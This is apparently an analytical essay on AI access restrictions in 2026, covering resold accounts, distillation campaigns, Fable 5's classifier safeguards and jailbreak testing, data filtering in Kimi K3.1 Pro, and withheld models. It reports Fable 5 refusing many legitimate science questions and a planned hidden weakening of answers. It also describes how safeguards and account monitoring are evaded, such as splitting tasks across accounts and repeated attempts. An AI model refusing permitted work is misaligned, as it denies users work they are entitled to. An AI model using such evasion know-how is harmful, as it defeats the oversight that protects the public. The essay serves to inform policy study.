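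But the audit does show why the amount of resold access overstates how many people evade a ban. If a reseller sells a million requests to a restricted model and secretly sends 400,000 of them to a cheaper one, the ban has held for those 400,000, although the buyers don't know it. Spending overstates evasion further because, as Qian explains, resellers who keep switching accounts can make customers pay repeatedly for the same background text, without any extra help from Claude. The number of accounts understates evasion, because one account may serve hundreds of people.

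Resellers who substitute a weaker model probably fool careless buyers more often than dangerous ones. Someone using Claude to write emails may never notice the switch, but a company that wants Claude's answers as training data has a strong reason to test what it buys and the staff to do it.

### Chinese AI companies and distillation

The biggest known users of fraudulent Claude accounts were rival AI developers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of distillation, using Claude's answers to train their own models. They had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

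| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools as an agent |

Some of these accounts belonged to resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to notice. This fits Qian's complaint that American officials and companies describe the resellers as a tool that a few Chinese developers built for themselves, when the resellers serve a much larger market. Banning the network's accounts would have cut off many people who had nothing to do with distillation.

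Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at how accounts used Claude. A single request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. The company then looked for shared payment methods, matching network addresses and other traces. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

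These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it uses them to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But it had access to the account records, and it says other companies saw the same actors on their systems. Its identification of the three companies is more convincing than its claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, which account records alone can't establish.

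The US government made a broader accusation on September 8, 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic named. The advisory, which WaterISAC (2026) lists as AA26-251A, says the six have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also says they used transfer stations to get around regional limits, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness.

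The agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, one of the two models that the June order against Anthropic had barred foreign nationals from using. Anthropic separately reports that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but does not name the company responsible. If the agencies are right, a Chinese developer got the training data it needed from Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, which anyone in a supported country could use.

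At least one detail in the advisory is wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out at the beginning of that year. The error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about particular models, but it doesn't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic had already supported with its own records.

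CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* includes no reply from the six companies, but notes that distillation is common in legitimate research and that American AI companies also face lawsuits for training on other people's work. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. That defence concerns the legitimacy of distillation itself, not the use of fraudulent accounts. In the same article, an unnamed US official calls distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

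To prevent distillation, a ban also has to block a company before it collects Claude's answers. A hacker who loses access to Claude loses its help, but a company that already has millions of answers can keep training its own model on them after Anthropic closes every account. If the company then releases that model for anyone to download, people who never evaded a check can benefit too.

### Attackers who buy access

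On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

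This is the clearest official evidence that resellers supply people who want to cause harm, as well as programmers looking for a discount. The agency did not say how many attackers used resold access and how many used open models. The split matters because closing every reseller would barely hinder an attacker who can do the same work with a free open model.

An attacker who goes through a reseller is also harder to stop. Anthropic can close the account behind a harmful request, but this may cut off many other customers while the attacker moves to another account. It can also look for patterns across accounts, as it did with the distillation campaigns. Qian argues that pattern detection works much less well when someone divides a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and sends them through different accounts. She gives no example of an attacker doing so, but her argument is plausible because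 the distillation campaigns were conspicuous mainly for their size and repetitiveness.

### What the bans achieve

Qian concludes that blocking access rarely stops determined users and instead creates a profitable market in workarounds. An article in Just Security also argues that companies' technical defences have proven insufficient. It recommends penalties such as sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the government's plans will frighten Chinese developers.

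The price of resold access is the best evidence for this view. A restriction should make evasion expensive, but people who evade this one pay less than lawful customers. The resale market would probably survive even if Anthropic lifted the ban, because people would still want Claude at a tenth of the official price.

But a customer who pays a tenth of the price may get a weaker model, lose the service without notice, and hand private code to a stranger who might sell it. These risks matter more to a bank or a car manufacturer than to a student. The ownership rule therefore probably changed how some large companies behave, since a multinational can't easily explain to its auditors why it buys software from an anonymous individual. Anthropic expected to lose substantial revenue because of the rule, which suggests it didn't think every affected company could carry on as before.

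How much a ban adds to the reseller's own costs depends on the price of an account and how long it lasts. If an account costs c dollars and handles n exchanges before Anthropic closes it, replacing accounts adds

c / n

to the cost of each exchange. Anthropic's February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had cost $30, about what traders charged for a Worldcoin identity, the addition would have been about 4.5 cents per exchange. Closing accounts ten times as fast would raise it to 45 cents, and so would making each account ten times as expensive. The $30 is only an assumption, and all of those accounts came before the identity checks of April 2026. Moonshot's accounts also lasted much longer than the average. It used hundreds of them for 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 each, so the ban cost it far less per exchange.

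An extra 45 cents per exchange would ruin a business that sells short answers, but it would hardly matter to someone who wants to use a model to break into a company. It could matter to a developer that needs 13 million exchanges, who would pay nearly $6 million more. Faster detection therefore looks most useful against distillation and cheap mass resale, and least useful against an attacker who needs only a few good answers.

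Some evidence suggests that monitoring can also expose whole networks. Anthropic traced individual researchers and discovered MiniMax's plans before the company released its model. The ban deserves little of the credit, because it pushed these companies into hiding. If Anthropic had sold them access openly, it would have known who they were from the beginning. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, expects detection to keep improving and argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last. By September, the agencies were still describing campaigns that switched automatically to another supplier when a developer blocked them.

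Developers have begun to look at resellers as well as their customers. From November 20, 2026, OpenAI requires approval for outside services that offer direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This should help separate legitimate intermediaries from the rest, and an approved service could take on the duty of checking its own customers, as banks do. Transfer stations that pose as ordinary users won't apply, so OpenAI will still have to find them.

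The September advisory also recommends making answers subtly worse for accounts that a developer suspects of distillation. This could spoil the training data without warning the company collecting it. But the advisory says Chinese developers test for this. A wrongly suspected customer also wouldn't know that the answers had been made worse, and so wouldn't know to complain, unlike a Russian programmer in New Zealand who loses an account.

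A reseller in China controls which model receives a customer's request. If it forwards the request to Claude, Anthropic's servers still produce the answer, and Anthropic can read both. Qian therefore overstates the reseller's role when she writes that it, and not the American developer, controls the running of the model for customers in China. Anthropic no longer knows who is asking, but a classifier that blocks a dangerous request will block it whether it comes directly from a verified customer or through several resellers.

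## Restricting what the model will do: Fable 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for all users so that it could release the model to the public. The model is still capable of carrying out cyberattacks, but Anthropic blocks requests for help with them. Moonshot AI can't block requests to a model that people run on their own computers, so it removed hacking material from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither method depends on knowing who the user is, so people can't get around them by using someone else's passport.

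### What happens to a request

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers to Fable 5 that detect four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of leading AI models.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to tidy up some code. The classifiers find nothing to block, so Fable 5 answers. If the programmer then asks for a program that breaks into a server, a classifier flags the request and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete such high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The app tells the user about the switch. Software that uses the API gets a refusal unless its developer has turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8, according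 to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch.

With the fallback, a harmless user whom a classifier wrongly flags still gets an answer, though a weaker one. This makes false alarms less harmful, so Anthropic can flag more requests. The company said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic also decided to keep all requests and answers for 30 days, even those from business customers who use the model through another company's cloud platform. An attacker may spread the work over many requests that look harmless on their own, and the records help Anthropic find the pattern later. The company promised to use the records only for safety and to log each time an employee views them.

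Some customers disliked this rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a different system for businesses, which the company announced in September. Customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic says it can still detect misuse this way, but it will depend on customers to investigate their own employees, much as export officials depend on employers. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without any records being kept.

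### The safety margin

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity work that its classifiers should block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Blocked |
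| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Many allowed, many blocked |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allowed, apart from false alarms |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Some prohibited techniques also have defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers much more than defenders.

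A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so Anthropic has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly dangerous). An attacker's well-disguised request scores 30, and an honest programmer's question about a security flaw scores 20. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, it misses the attack. If it blocks everything above 10, it stops the attack but also blocks the programmer's question.

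### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The margin also affects how much a jailbreak is worth to an attacker. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds by what the user gets out of the model:

- A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but produces only material in the safety margin, or sometimes material that is ambiguous.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous help.
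- A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of dangerous tasks, as if the safeguards were not there.

The company also proposed scoring the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, on a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it.

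One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this measure, a jailbreak becomes less serious as other tools gain the same ability. The measure is reasonable, but it requires evaluators to keep testing other companies' models, including open-weight ones.

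### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get help with simple offensive tasks. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic tasks.

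The company also offered outsiders a bounty for breaking the safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks, but no universal one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing. A small team of experts may therefore learn more about a model's weaknesses than a much longer public contest, so the bounty results are only limited reassurance that the safeguards would stop a capable attacker.

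The institute's earlier work also suggests that these safeguards make an attack harder but not impossible. In its first public report on AI trends, it found that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to a UK government announcement. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. A few hours would discourage a casual user but not a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

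Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition of a jailbreak, which is one reason Anthropic wants a common scale.

The evidence on distillation is less favourable. Fable 5 launched with a classifier meant to detect it, yet US agencies later alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of Fable 5's output. If the agencies are right, the classifier missed much of the distillation. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one publicly known distillation technique, but at first only for new API accounts. That could make older accounts more valuable to resellers.

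### The bypass that Amazon reported

The bypass that led to the June order was a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and many other less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass was minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work in the safety margin.

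This comparison shows that the answers in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already get, but not whether the same technique, with more work, would have given access to the abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had. Anthropic also had a strong interest in getting the ban lifted, but it named the models it tested, which makes its claim easier for others to check.

The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

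Even at that rate, an attacker could eventually succeed by trying many times, as with identity checks. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. But Anthropic could notice the dozens of blocked attempts and close the account. Capability limits therefore work better when the developer can tell that repeated attempts come from the same person, which is difficult if that person switches to a new account every few attempts.

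### What legitimate users lost

The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Even before that change, independent testers had found that Fable 5 often refused legitimate questions, particularly about science.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered nearly 38 of every 100 questions after Fable 5 refused them. These were exam questions, so it is hard to see what danger the refusals prevented.

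Most other work was much less affected. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

The safeguards affected long tasks more. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When the safeguards handed work to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through a task, the pass rate was 17.6%. Anthropic's Claude Code software recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search for it to know which model had done the work.

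The restrictions affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it couldn't yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones with enough confidence. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Separating the requests is hard because research on treatments often involves dangerous materials. For example, scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

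Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. On August 7 it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get help with medical test results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

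Most of the original biology blocks were evidently unnecessary by Anthropic's standards. The company checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many it misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

Fable 5.1, released in September, raises the same problem in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because the model was now allowed to look for software flaws, which was often blocked before. Requests to test a network by attacking it, or to write an exploit, still go to a weaker Opus model.

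### Weakening answers without telling the user

For one subject, building leading AI models, Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5's help without telling users. The first version of the system card said that this would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could rewrite the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings, and it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

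Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. The hidden safeguard therefore partly enforced this rule about users without identifying them, by treating anyone who asked for this kind of help as a possible competitor.

The criticism began within hours of the launch on June 9. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. If so, access to this capability depended on the user's employer, although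 the company presented the safeguard as a limit on the model.

Anthropic apologised the next day, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 it had replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to an Opus model. The critics were right about this safeguard, because a researcher who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or use another model, while one who gets a subtly worse answer may build on it without knowing anything is wrong. Hidden weakening also makes false alarms almost impossible to count.

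### Removing the ability during training

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by November 4. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can do much less to monitor use or update safeguards (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Developers also can't rely much on refusals. When the British and American AI institutes tested the previous model, Kimi K3, its safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks, according to NIST.

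Moonshot noticed that its new model became better at hacking as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security problems in the exercises for reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

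It then compared the released model with a version it had trained without these cuts. Each had up to three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to get the software to run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

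| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth of the gain. An attacker who upgrades from Kimi K3 therefore gets a far better hacking tool, even though Moonshot deliberately weakened it.

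An attacker can also make more than three attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 81% after three attempts would mean a success rate of about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then exceed the other version's score of 90.5% after three. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, so extra attempts would help less than this, but they take an attacker very little effort.

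Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old code that rarely gets a security review.

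This principle is sensible, and few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without the cuts. But closed models have safeguards and account checks that don't apply to a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro. A free model that is slightly worse at hacking could be more useful to a criminal than a better one that refuses most requests. Moonshot also ran the tests itself and chose the benchmark.

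### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Research on filtering biology data has been more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of these threats than the others but did equally well on unrelated tests.

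The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Methods that train a finished model to refuse or forget had often failed after a few dozen steps. A little training restores knowledge that a model has only learned to suppress, but a filtered model has to learn the material from the beginning.

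But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool that could find it. Filtering therefore offers less protection against a user who already has documents containing that information. The models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what was filtered out.

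Hacking skill is probably harder to remove from a model than knowledge about pathogens. A filter can find documents about particular viruses, but much of the skill needed to exploit software is also needed to write and repair it. Moonshot kept the ordinary coding data because customers want a model that can program, and the released model still solved 81% of the hacking tasks.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) describes another approach, which directs what a model learns about a chosen subject into a separate set of parameters that can be deleted after training. In one experiment, the researchers removed biology from what a small model had learned from Wikipedia. The model needed seven times as much further training to relearn biology as a model treated with an existing unlearning method.

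If this worked for the largest models, a developer could train one model, release a version without the dangerous knowledge to everyone, and keep the full version for vetted users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 divide users in a similar way, but Fable 5 still contains the dangerous abilities, so users can reach them with a jailbreak.

### Deciding who gets the exception

Both approaches also take useful abilities away from defenders. Fable 5 blocks requests that a company needs help with when it hires experts to attack its own network. Anthropic writes that legitimate work in the high-risk category differs from an attack in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expected to block these requests until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust.

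By September Anthropic had created two programmes for such people. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to use some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models later. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved researchers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional biology, while the other safeguards stay in place. The US government helped set up this programme. At first only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a biologist in France whom Fable 5.1 refused had to wait, even if the project was harmless.

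Limiting what the model will do still makes vetting easier, because most people never need an exception. The developer also has less reason to exclude people by nationality, since unvetted users from any country would get a model without the most dangerous abilities.

But the exceptions have the same weaknesses as any other user-level restriction, as the April breach of Mythos Preview showed. Fable 5's classifiers can't stop someone who has access to Mythos 5.

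Removing the ability during training avoids this problem only if the developer doesn't keep a more capable version. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks, and defenders might reasonably ask to use it. If Moonshot hosted it for them, the company would have to decide which applicants were defenders.

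## Withholding a model from everyone or releasing it late

A developer can avoid judging applicants by giving a model to nobody, but this also denies it to everyone who would have used it well. Developers withheld three leading American models to different degrees between April and July 2026, and some customers kept access to two of them.

### Three degrees of withholding

The June shutdown of Fable 5 came closest to full withdrawal. No customer could use the model from June 12 until July 1.

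In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview by choice. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model to the public until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities. Only companies Anthropic picked could use it. The public got a model of the same class nine weeks later, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked it to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 companies got a preview on June 26. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has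 Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8.

| Model | Who kept access | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No customers | 19 days |
| Mythos Preview | About 40 companies at first, about 200 by early June | 63 days, for a model of the same class with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | About 12 days until the government cleared a broad launch |

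### What the June shutdown cost

The shutdown disrupted customers' work within hours. The programmer Simon Willison was sending requests to Fable 5 that evening when they began to fail, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know whether the model would return.

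Anthropic said it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 was three days old, so this probably counts everyone who had access, including people who never used it. Most customers could switch to the company's other models, which kept working. But Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the order had disrupted its business because its developers in Canada lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. Normal service took longer than 19 days to resume because Anthropic capped use at half the usual weekly limits until July 7, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

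Security teams lost Mythos 5, and approved users outside the government's June 26 list had to wait at least until Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. Firms that still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, since the order named only the two newest models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws defenders would have found in those weeks.

Foreign reactions focused mostly on a possible future shutdown. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. In SC Media UK, the head of a software company advises businesses to treat AI models as outside dependencies, as they already treat cloud providers. These statements of concern don't establish that any government or company changed supplier. The SC Media UK article also attributes Fable 5's return to a new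 system for verifying nationality, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Lutnick's reported conditions mention one.

The only usage figure from the period comes from *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which reports that in late June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models. GLM-5.2 was new and cheap, and low-priced Chinese models were already attracting American customers, so the ranking doesn't show that the shutdown led anyone to switch. Stratfor, a political risk firm, warned that restrictions of this kind could help Chinese rivals win foreign sales. The ban was a poor test of that prediction because it lasted less than three weeks, and customers who expect a model back soon have little reason to rebuild their products around another one.

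### Whether anyone used the time

Withdrawing a model works where identity checks have failed, because nobody can use a borrowed passport or a resold account to reach a model that is switched off. It also works against people whom no check would catch, such as an approved employee who later decides to misuse the model.

A developer can repair its safeguards while a model is withheld. In June, Anthropic used the shutdown to train a classifier against the bypass that Amazon had reported. But it could probably have trained the same classifier with the model still running, so the shutdown's benefit was preventing whatever harm the bypass would have done in the meantime. Weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, so that harm would probably have been small unless attackers could have taken the technique much further.

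The April decision has better evidence behind it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic also gave its partners $100 million in credits to use the model and donated $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The credits mattered because defenders who can't afford the model gain little from early access to it.

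Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they are defending their own company's decision. Their figure also counts flaws that defenders found, but someone still has to write a repair for each flaw, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Mozilla's 271 repaired flaws in Firefox are stronger evidence, because browsers usually update themselves. A flaw in the control software of a water plant may stay open for years after someone reports it.

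Mythos Preview's head start lasted between four and six months. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in mid-August, about 18 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By September 29, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding that the safeguards are weak agrees with what British testers found for earlier open-weight models.

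Some sceptics doubt that Anthropic needed to withhold Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, they argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 came out the same month, so Anthropic's decision did not keep abilities of this kind off the market for long. The lack of a catastrophe is less persuasive, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. Its launch doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without them.

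### How soon a substitute arrives

Withholding a model protects people only until attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. An open-weight model is the most important substitute because nobody can withdraw it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay in days. It counts from the date a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability to the date the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. No open-weight model had overtaken it by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

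Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on general ability since January. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity comparison, while Mythos Preview scored 165 and the best closed models 171. They caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines 70 short security tasks with simulated attacks on whole networks.

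| Source | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |

The cybersecurity estimates are the better guide to what withholding Mythos Preview achieved. Raschka's three-month estimate is for a model from which Moonshot had deliberately removed hacking material, so that model's lag in hacking may be longer. AISI also found that the lag, which was between six and ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. But AISI's range for July overlaps with the 2025 range, and Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of the 2025 range, so it is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking.

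Headlines can make a substitute for a restricted model seem to arrive sooner than it does. In June, security researchers said that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding, and SecureWorld's *Alert* argued that this changed the whole strategy of restricting Mythos. But the US government's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) put the model's cyber abilities only level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In AISI's simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. SecureWorld's argument was premature in June, though it became much stronger once GLM-5.3 arrived.

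AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. If the lag is six months, a software company with early access has up to six months to find and fix flaws in its software. If the lag falls to two months, the company may not finish before attackers have an equally good tool. The restriction's drawbacks don't shrink in the same way, since the developer still has to turn customers away and legitimate users still go without. A restriction can therefore stop being worthwhile if the lag shortens, even if nobody evades it.

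Restrictions may also affect the lag. Developers of open-weight models need access to a closed model to train on its answers, and US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Fable 5. If that is true, withholding Fable 5 for longer would also have delayed a substitute. No published estimate separates this effect from Chinese developers' own progress.

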